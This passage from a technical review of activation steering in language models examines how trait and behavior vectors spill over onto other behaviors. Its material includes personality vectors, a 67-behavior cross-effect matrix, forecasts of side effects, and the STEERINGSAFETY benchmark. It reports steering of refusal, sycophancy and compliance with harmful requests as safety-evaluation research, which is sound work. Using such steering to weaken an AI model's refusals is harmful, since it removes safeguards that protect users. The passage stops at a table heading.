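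The published numbers make a halo effect more plausible. Nearly all the shifts are multiples of 1/10 when the steered trait is openness, 1/9 for conscientiousness and agreeableness, and 1/8 for extraversion and neuroticism. These denominators match the number of questions for each trait in the standard 44-item questionnaire, so the judge probably rated all five traits using only the answers to the steered trait's questions. An answer about being talkative is weak evidence of conscientiousness, so the judge would have had to rely on a general impression. The study had no human ratings to check this.

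Orthogonalization also seemed to reduce fluency. With the extraversion vector added, fluency was 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.9 for untreated vectors. However, the 4.9 figure comes from an earlier paper by the same group, so other differences between the runs may have contributed.

In earlier work, *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) argue that the five traits share a small set of dimensions. They projected each trait vector onto those dimensions before steering with it. In four models, three principal components captured 93% to 96% of the variation among the five trait vectors, though the top three components of any five vectors capture at least 60%. When vectors share most of their dimensions, removing the overlap leaves less of each one, and the 2026 paper warns that full orthogonalization can reduce steering strength. In its results for Llama,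 however, the average intended shift did not fall, perhaps because symmetric orthogonalization changed each vector only moderately and gave it a length of one.

### The nervous and careless vectors

A more favorable result comes from Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*. They built ten vectors for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for each end of the five traits. The model answered questions under instructions to show a trait or avoid it, and the vector was the difference in means between the two sets of answers. The nervous and careless vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.601, which the team attributes to texts that describe anxious people as less attentive. (The contrasting instructions, which another language model wrote, could also have introduced the link.)

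The team added only the nervous vector and had a judge score both traits from 0 to 100.

| Measured trait | No steering | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Careless | 2.8 | 10.5 | 18.2 |

At α = 2, nervousness rose by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4, or 18% as much. Feng and colleagues say that such side effects stay below 20% of the intended effect, but at α = 1 the proportion was 24%.

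The nervous vector raised carelessness by 7.7 points, much less than its overlap with the careless vector alone would predict. Adding the careless vector itself at α = 1 raised carelessness by 81.0 points. If the two vectors have similar lengths and the effect is proportional to the amount of the careless vector added, a 60% overlap should add about 49 points. Perhaps the later layers respond mainly to a part of the careless vector that the nervous one lacks. Or carelessness may rise steeply only when nearly all of the careless vector is added, in which case the prediction of 49 points is too high.

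The two vectors even had opposite effects on a third behavior, compliance with harmful requests. The model complied with 25.3% of these requests without steering, 21.1% with the nervous vector and 29.1% with the careless one. These differences are small, but the vectors' cosine similarity of 0.6 gives no reason to expect opposite effects.

### What differs between the studies

The same link appears much stronger in the study by Bhandari and colleagues. After symmetric orthogonalization, steering Llama toward neuroticism raised that trait by 3.25 points and lowered conscientiousness by 2.50 points, a drop 77% as large as the rise.

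One likely cause is the choice of questions. Without steering, the nervous and careless scores match those Feng and colleagues report when testing each trait separately, so the team probably scored carelessness on questions designed to reveal it, whereas Bhandari and colleagues appear to have scored conscientiousness on questions about neuroticism. Questions about the trait being scored give the judge relevant evidence, so it has less need to rely on a general impression.

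The studies also used different kinds of contrast data. Feng and colleagues had the same model write both sides under opposite instructions, whereas Bhandari and colleagues used existing texts labeled high or low. Differences in style between those texts could have become part of several vectors. The studies used different models too, and neither varied these factors one at a time.

It also matters which results were reported. Bhandari and colleagues publish all 20 unintended effects for each full treatment, while the nervous–careless test covers one pair in one direction. Two other pairs of PERSONA vectors had higher similarities: outgoing and careless (0.635), and calm and dependable (0.751).

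*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much the other traits move on average, ignoring sign, per unit of movement in the steered trait. Using this measure would make such results easier to compare. Dividing the averages for Llama after symmetric orthogonalization gives a rough value of 0.7. Calculating a comparable figure for the PERSONA vectors would require results for the other pairs.

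### Sycophancy and warmth in one coordinate system

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer et al., 2026) reports one of the few direct tests of how sycophancy steering affects warmth, using sycophancy and warmth vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat.

| Steering | Sycophancy score | Warmth score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Sycophancy subtracted | 46.0 | 26.5 |
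| Warmth added | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, ordinary vectors | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, additive version of the new method | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| Both, version that sets a target level | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered warmth by 35.0 points, nearly as much as it lowered sycophancy. Adding the warmth vector hardly affected sycophancy, but it raised warmth by only 4.5 points, so this isn't strong evidence of a one-way link. Language models also generated the warmth data, which may share wording or tone with the sycophancy data.

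With the new method, the model kept more of its warmth at the same level of sycophancy. The method describes the relevant part of an activation as an amount of the sycophancy vector plus an amount of the warmth vector. Changing one amount doesn't change the other, which is what Ogasawara and colleagues mean by calling the result orthogonal.

This differs from subtracting a projection. With the example vectors from the start of the section, an activation might be 2a + 3b. Raising the amount of a by 1 gives 3a + 3b, the same result as adding a. The amount of b stays at 3, but the activation still moves 0.6 along b. Because the additive version uses the same directions as ordinary steering, it can improve on it only by using different amounts of the two vectors. The 12-point gain in warmth must therefore come from better-chosen strengths. The other version sets the final amount of each vector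 instead of adding a fixed amount, so the change depends on the starting activation. It performed almost the same.

### Applying two vectors together

Those last three rows involve two vectors at once, so they concern whether both intended effects appear rather than whether one vector changes a behavior that nobody is steering. Adding two vectors of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.6 moves the activation 1.6 units in each vector's direction, which may be too far. With a cosine similarity of −0.6, the activation moves only 0.4 units in each direction, and both effects may be weak.

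Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits in Qwen3-8B, including sycophancy, humor, anger and the Big Five. They added both vectors at layer 20, at the highest strength they used. A pair was "constructive" if both traits scored at least 50 out of 100 and neither fell more than 20 points below its score when steered alone. It was "dominant" if one trait stayed at 50 or above while the other fell by more than 20 points, and "destructive" if both fell by more than 20.

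The model already expressed three of the traits strongly without steering, and it expressed the other 16 mainly under steering. Some pairs drawn from the 16 were destructive, but none of the 51 pairs that included one of the three default traits were. This may be weak evidence about how the vectors combine, since the model tends to show a default trait with or without its vector.

A destructive result also doesn't mean that either vector alone suppresses the other trait. Adding two equally long vectors at right angles gives a vector 1.41 times as long as either one, or 1.79 times as long if their cosine similarity is 0.6. Zeng and colleagues applied both vectors at maximum strength, so some pairs may have failed because the combined vector was too long. Repeating the test with the combined length held fixed would show whether the cause was this length or a conflict between particular traits.

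Feng and colleagues found that the inventive and nervous vectors had additive side effects on carelessness, which rose by 0.7 points with the inventive vector, 7.7 with the nervous vector and 8.4 with both. The compassionate and outgoing vectors, however, interacted. Subtracting the compassionate vector alone lowered the compassion score from 90.8 to 71.8, but with the outgoing vector also active, the score fell only from 91.0 to 85.3. The outgoing vector thus blocked most of the intended drop in compassion, though the researchers present this experiment as evidence of independence because the outgoing score barely changed.

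In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent such interactions by training each new vector on a mixture of ordinary activations and activations that the earlier vectors had shifted. In Llama-3-8B, this produced stronger trait expression than training the vectors separately, at the same fluency. Their main example combined high extraversion, low agreeableness and high neuroticism. Bhandari and colleagues found that raising neuroticism alone lowers agreeableness, so spillover may have helped produce that profile.

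*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sum of several vectors with a single rotation of the activation toward a combined direction. It reports stronger and more balanced control than ordinary addition in three models. Its main score covers only the targeted traits, so it can't show whether the method also reduces spillover to other behaviors.

### Similarity changes with the layer

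The cosine similarity between two vectors may differ from layer to layer. Vennemeyer and colleagues built two agreement vectors for Qwen3-30B, and an experimenter comparing them could conclude that the behaviors share a direction or that they don't, depending on the layer.

The relative lengths of the vectors also change with depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, Ghasemi and colleagues compared the longest trait vector with the shortest at three depths. The ratio of their lengths was 2.8 at layer 7, fell to 1.4 by layer 14 and had risen slightly, to 1.6, by layer 21. The trait with the longest vector changed too. If an experimenter adds vectors without rescaling them, the trait that dominates the sum may therefore depend on the layer. At layer 14, Ghasemi and colleagues' vectors for a concise and an expert tone had a cosine similarity of −0.45, while those for a casual and an empathetic tone had a similarity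 of 0.46.

Averaging over layers may be another reason why interference remained in the experiment by Bhandari and colleagues. They averaged each trait's vector over layers and orthogonalized the averages, but steered at particular layers. Two averaged vectors can be orthogonal even if one of them still overlaps with the other trait's direction at the layer being steered.

Even if the experimenter removes the overlap at the right layer, later layers can restore it. To check, the experimenter can run the same text with and without steering, subtract the unsteered activations from the steered ones at each later layer, and compare the difference with behavior B's vector for that layer. If the similarity starts at zero and then rises, later layers have restored the overlap. The experimenter still has to examine the model's output to tell whether behavior B has changed. The cross-effect matrix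 for 67 behaviors allows a much broader test of whether similarity predicts such changes.

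## Measuring the effect of every vector on every behavior

The experiments so far tested each vector on a handful of other behaviors, mostly ones the researchers already suspected it would change. Ong and colleagues built a vector for each of 67 behaviors and scored all 67 while each vector was active. They did this in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The results for each model form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behavior and a column for each measured one.

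The behaviors come from seven areas of chatbot use, including coding, tutoring, customer support and safety. Examples include empathy, humor, writing tests for code and declining borderline requests. The list doesn't include sycophancy or corrigibility. The entry nearest to sycophancy is pushing back when a question contains a false premise, which is close to its opposite.

### From scores to one cell

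Ong and colleagues wrote roughly 50 pairs of contrast prompts for each behavior, with one prompt in each pair calling for the behavior and the other discouraging it. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt and took the difference between the two groups' means.

They then steered each model on 96 new prompts, 16 from each of six contexts: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests.

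For every vector, the model answered each prompt four times at each of five evenly spaced coefficients, producing 1,920 answers per vector and about 128,000 per model. The judge, Google's Gemma-4-31B, rated every answer on all 67 behaviors, using a scale from 1 to 4 for nearly all of them.

Here is how one cell comes out of these ratings, using invented numbers. Suppose the vector is for using analogies and the measured behavior is keeping an explanation simple enough for a beginner. On one prompt, the scores are:

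| Coefficient α | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of four answers | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

The next step is to fit a straight line through the points. Because the coefficients average zero, the line's slope is the sum of α × score divided by the sum of α², or 0.012 / 0.001 = 12 points per unit of α. The usable range of coefficients is 0.04 wide, so the line rises by 12 × 0.04 = 0.48 points across that range.

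The slope varies by prompt and may be negative for some. If the 96 slopes average 5.5, the matrix entry M is 5.5, and the change over the usable range is 5.5 × 0.04 = 0.22 points. Ong and colleagues report effects as the change over this range. The range runs from the strongest subtraction to the strongest addition, so someone who only adds the vector should expect about half the reported change.

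The usable range of steering strengths also differs between vectors. In Gemma-3-4B, it runs from ±0.008 for the most disruptive vectors to ±0.06 for the mildest. The reported changes therefore compare vectors at their own maximum usable strengths, not at equal strengths.

A straight-line fit can miss some effects. In Raj's free-text test, hallucination rose whether he added or subtracted the hallucination vector, and a line through such results is nearly flat. Ong and colleagues checked for curvature and found a real but small amount. But they checked only cells with a significant slope, so they would have missed a behavior that changes in the same direction whether the vector is added or subtracted.

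### Which cells are more than noise

A cell counts as a link only if its 96 slopes agree well enough. The test divides their average by its standard error:

t = M / (s / √96)

Here s is the standard deviation of the slopes. If s is 15 in the invented example, the standard error is about 1.53 and t is about 3.6. If the vector had no effect on the behavior, the average slope would be at least this far from zero about once in 2,000 tries.

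The Gemma-3-4B matrix has 3,432 cells outside the diagonal, so with the usual cutoff of p < 0.05, about 172 would pass even if no vector had any side effects. Ong and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false links among those reported, here to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the one at rank k with 0.05 × k / 3,432, and accepts every cell up to the last rank where the p-value is no larger than that threshold. In Gemma-3-4B, 1,124 cells passed, which puts the effective cutoff near 0.016. About 56 of those links could still be false.

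These counts include rows only for vectors that moved their own behavior in the intended direction. Behaviors whose vectors failed this check stayed in the matrix as columns.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors that passed | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Cells tested | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,102 |
| Significant links | 1,124 (33%) | 1,676 (49%) | 1,562 (50%) |
| Median size of a link, in points | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
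| Links larger than half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

On average, a vector changed between 22 and 33 behaviors besides its own, but the number varied a lot between vectors. In Gemma-3-4B, the vector for initiative changed 36 other behaviors, and the one for detecting harmful intent changed nine. The smallest change the design could reliably detect was 0.10 to 0.12 points, so an empty cell means that any effect was too small to detect reliably.

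The links are also similar across different prompts. When Ong and colleagues computed each matrix twice, once from each half of the prompts, the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.73 to 0.86. Of the 100 largest effects in either version, at least 99% had the same sign in the other.

But both halves used the same vectors. The significance test has the same limit, since it only checks whether one fixed vector has a consistent effect across prompts, not whether a vector built from 50 other pairs would have the same effect. A confound in the contrast data would push in the same direction on every prompt, so its effect would easily pass the test.

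### One pattern from terse to elaborate

Some of the strongest links in Gemma-3-4B are between behaviors that seem to have little to do with each other.

| Steered behavior | Measured behavior | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining policies clearly | Initiative | +1.09 |
| Driving toward a solution | Giving examples | +1.04 |
| Minimal answers | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Adding security defenses to code | Initiative | +0.92 |
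| Using analogies | Simplicity for beginners | +0.89 |
| Explaining policies clearly | Punchy advertising copy | −0.89 |

In most of these, the vector makes answers either fuller or terser. Ong and colleagues found the same pattern across the whole matrix, where it accounts for about 64% of the variance in all three models. The pattern runs from initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching at one end to punchy copy and minimal answers at the other.

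A pattern of this kind gives each row and each column one number, and predicts each cell by multiplying its row number by its column number. Suppose the row numbers are 1 for the initiative vector and −0.8 for the minimal-answer vector, and the column numbers are 0.9 for giving examples and −0.5 for punchiness. The initiative vector should then raise examples by 0.9 and lower punchiness by 0.5, while the minimal-answer vector should lower examples by 0.72 and raise punchiness by 0.4. This example uses four numbers to predict four cells, but in a 52-by-67 matrix, 119 numbers predict 3,484 cells.

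The rest of the matrix is also fairly simple. After putting every measured behavior on the same scale, Ong and colleagues estimated that it contains about five patterns of comparable size in each model, compared with 23 to 26 after they shuffled the entries.

The main pattern, elaboration, dominates the variance because it produces the largest effects, but 43% to 50% of individual links lie mostly outside it. At least 80% of links keep their sign when it is subtracted. Links to the core safety behaviors come mostly from outside the pattern in the two Gemma models, while in Qwen2.5-7B the pattern accounts for more than half of their squared size.

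Some of the links may reflect overlapping definitions. The rubrics for initiative and security hardening both reward doing something without being asked, and at least seven of the 67 definitions use the word "proactively". Similarity between the rubric texts predicted very little of the matrix overall (rank correlations of 0.07 to 0.10), so shared wording can't explain the links in general, but it could still inflate a few of the largest effects.

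### When two behaviors affect each other in opposite ways

The thoroughness vector raises uncertainty disclosure in Gemma-3-4B, but the uncertainty vector lowers thoroughness. The two effects had opposite signs like this in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both were significant, or 39 pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 95 in Gemma-3-12B and 53 in Qwen2.5-7B.

A stricter test required both effects in a pair to hold up in their observed directions. It confirmed all 39 pairs in the smallest model, 89 of the 90 testable pairs in Gemma-3-12B, and 46 of 53 in Qwen2.5-7B.

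No symmetric measure of similarity can correctly predict two vectors' effects on each other's behaviors when those effects differ. For example, the cosine similarity of a with b is the same as that of b with a, so it gives one prediction for both effects. If the true effects are +0.3 and −0.2, any nonzero prediction has the wrong sign for one of them. The prediction with the smallest squared error is 0.05, which misses both by 0.25.

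Effects in opposite directions can come from the contrast data, without any intricate arrangement inside the model. For example, a toy model's activation could have three numbers, for thoroughness, uncertainty disclosure and elaboration. The contrast prompts for thoroughness also ask for long answers, so that vector is (1, 0, 0.5). The prompts for uncertainty disclosure happen to encourage short, guarded answers, so that vector is (0, 1, −0.5). Longer answers raise the scores for both thoroughness and uncertainty disclosure by 0.4 times the elaboration number.

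Steering toward thoroughness then raises uncertainty disclosure by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, while steering toward uncertainty disclosure lowers thoroughness by the same amount. The two vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.2, which matches the sign of the second effect but not the first. The two behaviors have no direct link in this toy model, and the conflict would disappear if the uncertainty prompts invited longer answers. Ong and colleagues don't report what produced the effects in the real pair, so their result fits this explanation as well as one in which the model itself links the behaviors.

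### How much cosine similarity predicts

Ong and colleagues tested how well cosine similarity predicts effects for held-out behaviors. For each behavior, they fitted a line relating similarity to measured effect, using only pairs that didn't include that behavior. They then used the line to predict every effect of that behavior's vector and every other vector's effect on that behavior. They scored the predictions by the share of variation explained, where zero means no better than guessing the average.

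| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cosine similarity | 6% | 1% | 19% |
| Best variant for that model | 22% | 23% | 19% |

The best variant for the Gemma models was "whitening", which gives less weight to directions in which ordinary activations vary a lot. The team picked the best variant for each model after seeing the results, so even 23% is optimistic for a new model, where no one would know in advance which variant to use.

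Asymmetry only partly explains these low figures. The signs match in 74% to 82% of the pairs with two significant effects, so a symmetric score could in principle have predicted much of the matrix. Cosine similarity mostly failed on those pairs too. One likely cause is the nonlinear processing in later layers, described in the previous section.

Raj reached a similar conclusion using two-choice questions in four models. The similarity between his seven vectors predicted their effects on each other's behaviors only modestly better than chance.

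Developers commonly check the safety of a new vector by comparing it with the model's refusal vector, and they treat low similarity as reassuring. Ong and colleagues found slightly negative correlations, from −0.22 to −0.11, between a vector's similarity to the refusal vector and its measured effect on refusal. The uncertainty intervals include zero but exclude correlations above about 0.2, and even a correlation of 0.2 would be too weak to make the check useful.

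### Forecasting from unsteered text

Filling in one matrix takes roughly 180 to 210 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Ong and colleagues therefore looked for a way to predict the side effects without steering the model at all. Their forecast for the effect of vector v on a measured behavior is

M = (Wv) · r

The experimenter steers the model by adding the vector v to the activations at one layer. The matrix W estimates how this will change the activations four or five layers later. To find W, the team ran the model without steering on ordinary text and recorded the activations at both layers. They then fitted a linear map that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones, with a penalty that keeps the entries of W small.

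The last part, r, is a probe. This vector is fitted, again on unsteered text, so that its dot product with the later activation predicts the judge's score for the measured behavior. The final dot product shows how far the transformed push points in the direction that usually goes with a high score.

In the toy model above, suppose the layers between the two points increase elaboration by a fifth and leave the other numbers unchanged. The thoroughness vector (1, 0, 0.5) becomes Wv = (1, 0, 0.6). The probe for uncertainty disclosure is (0, 1, 0.4), so the forecast effect of the thoroughness vector on uncertainty disclosure is 0.6 × 0.4 = +0.24. For the reverse effect, the uncertainty vector becomes (0, 1, −0.6) and the probe for thoroughness is (1, 0, 0.4), so the forecast is −0.24. The signs can differ because the formula uses a vector for the steered behavior and a probe for the measured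 one.

The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects for a vector that the method hasn't seen before.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Whitened cosine similarity | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without W | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Full forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the most similar measured vector | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
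| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast does better than similarity but stays far below the limit. Copying the effects of a similar vector works even better, but it requires an already measured matrix. The table covers only the 37 to 46 behaviors that the probes could detect reliably. On all 67 behaviors, the forecast's scores fall to between 0.22 and 0.30.

Ong and colleagues also looked at the tenth of cells where the forecast predicted the largest effects. The forecast got the sign right in 68% to 78% of them, while always guessing the more common sign would have been right in 50% to 58%. However, the appendix reports that ordinary cosine similarity got the sign right in 66% to 75% of its own strongest predictions, and the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error in every model. This is consistent with the argument about asymmetry,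 because most linked pairs have matching signs. The forecast has clearer advantages in ranking effects and in covering behaviors for which no working vector exists.

The forecast is poor at finding the largest side effects. Its strongest tenth of predictions included only 18% to 23% of the largest measured effects, although it got the sign right on at least 90% of those. A much simpler rule, listing the behaviors that other vectors change most on average, did better. When each method flagged five behaviors per vector, the rule found 2.1 to 2.7 of the largest effects, while the forecast found 1.3 to 1.7.

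The simple rule works because some behaviors move easily under almost any vector. The measured behavior alone accounts for 34% to 49% of the variation in effect size, compared with 5% to 15% for the steered behavior alone. A developer with a measured matrix should therefore test the generally sensitive behaviors first and use the forecast to guess which way they will move.

Most of the forecast's error comes from the probes. When Ong and colleagues refitted r using the measured effects of other vectors, and replaced Wv with the actual change in activations, the rank correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. Evidently, a direction that can be used to detect a behavior in ordinary text does not always produce that behavior. These results don't help explain where spillover comes from, because the formula takes v as given and applies equally to contaminated and clean vectors.

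### What the controls rule out

Ong and colleagues ran several controls to check that the matrix wasn't an artifact of their measurements. The random vectors mentioned earlier hardly moved the scores, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This is good evidence that disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction isn't enough to produce the links. But this control covered only six cells, out of more than 3,000 per model, and used one random seed.

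Random vectors sometimes have larger effects. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and by 7.8 at twice that strength. A random vector is also a weak baseline because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, it is almost at right angles to the steering vector and so contains almost none of that vector's confounds.

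A tougher control uses the same contrast data but randomly swaps which side of each pair counts as having the behavior. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) found that this control has the opposite problem, because the swaps rarely cancel the behavior exactly and rescaling the small remainder to full length restores much of it. About a quarter of their swapped vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector. Such a vector may have an effect because it still contains the behavior, the confound or both.

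Response length might also explain the pattern. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) reports that judges tend to rate longer replies as friendlier and more empathetic. Ong and colleagues tested this explanation by multiplying how much each vector lengthens answers by how much each behavior's score rises with length. This accounted for at most 19% of the variation, the figure given earlier. They also adjusted every score for the length of its answer and rebuilt the matrix, and the main pattern then explained an even larger share, 71% to 76%. So the pattern doesn't come only from the judge rewarding long answers. But the adjustment can't remove differences in content, since an answer with three examples is more elaborate than a rambling one of the same length.

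The team also had the judge score unsteered answers, and the largest pattern explained only 9% to 10% of the variation in those scores. If the rubrics overlapped so much that their scores always moved together, one pattern should have dominated here too, so redundant rubrics are an unlikely cause. This result is weaker evidence against the judge carry-over discussed earlier, because unsteered answers may differ little in how elaborate they are, and a judge's overall impression might affect many scores only when steering changes the text a lot.

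The second judge, Qwen-3.6-27B, agreed closely with the first, but this is limited reassurance because it used the same rubrics and rescored only some of the texts. The human ratings are more worrying because their agreement with the judge's reached the passing mark of 0.70 on only four of 15 behaviors: harmful-intent detection, empathy, simplicity for beginners and analogy use. Agreement ranged from 0.30 to 1.00. The rater scored 20 texts per behavior, starting from drafts that a language model had written.

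The 15 behaviors included those in the strongest links, such as initiative, giving examples, step-by-step teaching, punchiness and minimal answers. These five define the main pattern, and none of them passed. With only 20 texts per behavior, the estimates are rough. A measured correlation of 0.70 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.9, so some behaviors may have failed by chance. Even so, there is little human evidence that the scores behind the main pattern measure the behaviors they are named after.

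### An elaboration feature shared by the prompts

Even if the judge's scores are accurate, the main pattern could come from the contrast prompts. Most of the 67 behaviors involve doing something extra, such as giving examples, naming sources, stating assumptions or writing tests. Prompts that encourage this extra work usually call for fuller answers than prompts that discourage it.

*AmbiSteer* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, warns that paired responses can differ in length and wording as well as in the intended behavior. Ong and colleagues avoided part of this problem by recording activations before the model answered, but those activations can still contain features that affect the answer's length.

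Suppose vector i is the sum of its intended direction and some amount kᵢ of a common elaboration feature. If one unit of that feature changes behavior j by sⱼ, the unwanted part of the vector changes it by

kᵢ × sⱼ

The effect of a shared confound would be a row number times a column number, the same form as the main pattern. A confound would therefore produce one dominant pattern even if the intended directions had no effect on each other's behaviors.

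A vector's weight in the main pattern has a correlation of 0.93 to 0.94 with how much the vector lengthens answers, which fits this explanation. The correlation fits the other explanation equally well. The model may rely on one internal feature for elaboration whenever it gives examples, adds tests or states assumptions. Any good vector for those behaviors would then contain that feature, regardless of the prompts used to build the vector.

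None of the controls changes the contrast prompts, so they can't show whether the elaboration in the vectors comes from the model or from the prompts. A random vector isn't built from the prompts, and the length adjustment changes only the scores. The unsteered answers involve no vectors, and the second judge and the human rater read text produced with the same vectors. The evidence mostly supports Ong and colleagues' conclusion that the structure comes from steering and not from their evaluation method.

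Before comparing vectors by cosine similarity, Ong and colleagues sometimes removed the largest component that the vectors had in common. This cut the share of variation explained by the best variant from 22% to 0.5% in Gemma-3-4B, from 23% to 3% in Gemma-3-12B and from 19% to 3% in Qwen2.5-7B, so the vectors share something that helps to predict their effects. But in Gemma-3-12B, the same step raised the share explained by ordinary cosine similarity from 1% to 23%. They don't identify the common component as elaboration, and they removed it only for this comparison. The matrix they were predicting still came from steering with the full vectors.

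Finding the same pattern in three models doesn't settle the matter either, since a flaw in how the prompts describe the 67 behaviors could affect all three. Two experiments that Ong and colleagues don't report would help. One would rebuild the vectors from prompts that ask for equally long and detailed answers on both sides, and the other would subtract the common component from every vector and steer again.

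An elaboration confound couldn't explain the whole matrix, because nearly half of the individual links lie mostly outside the main pattern. Other confounds could produce those links, but each link would need its own explanation.

### A similar matrix made without vectors

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) built comparable matrices for 24 traits without using steering vectors. They brought out each trait with a system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, or reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait. Other traits typically moved about a quarter as much as the intended one.

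Fine-tuning shares some features of the steering matrix. The effect of training trait A on trait B poorly predicted the effect of training B on A (a rank correlation of 0.18), so asymmetry isn't unique to steering. Some traits also shifted similarly whatever the team was training. A trait's average shift across the other fine-tuning runs predicted its shift in a new run with a correlation of 0.58.

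Hunter and colleagues also included a control that the steering study lacks. They fine-tuned each model on three datasets built like the others but not meant to bring out any particular trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, this moved traits about half as much as typical spillover did. A steering version of this control would build a vector from pairs of prompts that follow the usual template but don't differ in any particular behavior. Any links that vector produced would have to come from the template or steering itself.

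Hunter and colleagues' comparison across models is evidence on whether spillover comes from the model or the training data. The best predictor of a model's spillover from fine-tuning was spillover from the same fine-tuning in other models, with a correlation of 0.71. Within a single model, spillover from system prompts predicted it less well (0.58), and spillover from reinforcement learning even less well (0.42). If spillover depended mainly on how each model organizes its traits, different methods in the same model should have agreed more closely. But models may also organize traits in similar ways, which would raise the agreement between them. Although they removed or rewrote questions that brought out unintended traits, Hunter and colleagues say they still can't separate the two causes, because ordinary text always carries cues about more than one trait.

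## Spillover across safety benchmarks and steering methods

Ong and colleagues built all their vectors the same way. If a second method aimed at the same behavior in the same model changed different behaviors, spillover would depend on the method as well. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) compared five steering methods on one set of safety tests in *STEERINGSAFETY*, a benchmark they first released as SteeringControl. The 2026 version, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers nine safety perspectives and 18 datasets.

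A perspective is a group of related tests. "Social behaviors", for example, covers sycophancy, favoring the developer's own products, claiming human traits and fostering a false friendship with the user. "Normative judgment" covers moral dilemmas and political opinions. The benchmark also separates extrinsic hallucination, where a model invents an answer to a factual question, from intrinsic hallucination, where its answer conflicts with a passage in the prompt.

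The main experiments steered refusal, hallucination and social bias in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The team used 40% of the examples in each steered dataset to compute the direction, 10% to choose the settings and the rest for testing.

### Five ways to find and apply a direction

| Method | How it finds the direction | What it does with it | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | Difference in means | Removes the activation's component along it | Every token, all layers |
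| ACE (affine concept editing) | Difference in means | Resets that component to its average in the negative examples | Every token, one layer |
| CAA | Difference in means, from two-choice questions | Adds a fixed amount | Tokens after the user's instruction, one layer |
| PCA (principal component analysis) | Direction in which all the examples vary most | Adds a fixed amount | Every token, one layer |
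| LAT (linear artificial tomography) | Direction in which differences between random pairs of examples vary most | Adds a fixed amount | Every token, several layers |

Suppose an activation has a component of 5 along some direction, and the negative examples average 2 along it. DIM changes the 5 to 0, and ACE changes it to 2. CAA, PCA and LAT add a multiple of the direction, so a coefficient of 2 would give 7. Only CAA, PCA and LAT use a steering vector in the strict sense, because the change DIM or ACE makes depends on the activation. The name "DIM" is slightly misleading, since ACE and CAA also compute their directions from a difference in means.

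PCA can pick up features that a difference in means cancels when the contrast data is balanced. For example, each activation might consist of two numbers. The first is +1 in examples with the behavior and −1 in the others. The second tracks topic and is +3 in half the examples in each group and −3 in the other half. The difference in means is (2, 0), so the topic cancels. But the topic has a variance of 9 and the behavior a variance of only 1, so the first principal component points entirely along the topic dimension. LAT has the same weakness because it ignores the labels when it pairs the examples.

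For the three methods that add a vector, the team scaled each direction to length one and tried whole-number coefficients from −3 to 3 at a range of layers. They kept the coefficient and layer with the best validation score. The selected coefficient can be negative. For CAA and extrinsic hallucination, it was 2 in Llama but −3 in Gemma.

### Effectiveness and entanglement

The benchmark has one score for the intended change and another for everything else. If y is a dataset's score without steering and y' its score with steering, then

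Effectiveness = average of (y' − y) over the datasets for the steered perspective

Entanglement = √[average of (y' − y)² over the datasets for all other perspectives]

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) similarly distinguishes "efficacy", whether steering changes the intended property, from "specificity", whether it changes only that property.

Suppose steering shifts results on three other datasets by +0.10, −0.10 and 0. The signed average is zero, which would suggest no side effects. Squaring the shifts before averaging prevents gains and losses from cancelling. The squares are 0.01, 0.01 and 0, which average about 0.0067, and the square root of that average is about 0.08.

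Squaring also makes an improvement count as much as a loss of the same size. Shifts of +0.10, +0.10 and 0 give the same score of 0.08, although nothing got worse. A single shift of 0.14 with two zeros also scores 0.08, because squaring gives large changes more weight.

Siu and colleagues separated harmful from beneficial entanglement, leaving out political views, where neither direction counts as better. Of 990 changes, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes were larger on average and made up 84.3% of the total squared size, so a high entanglement score in this benchmark usually indicates harm.

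### Which behaviors changed most

The table shows entanglement in percentage points for two of the steered perspectives, combined across methods and models. The harmful share is in parentheses.

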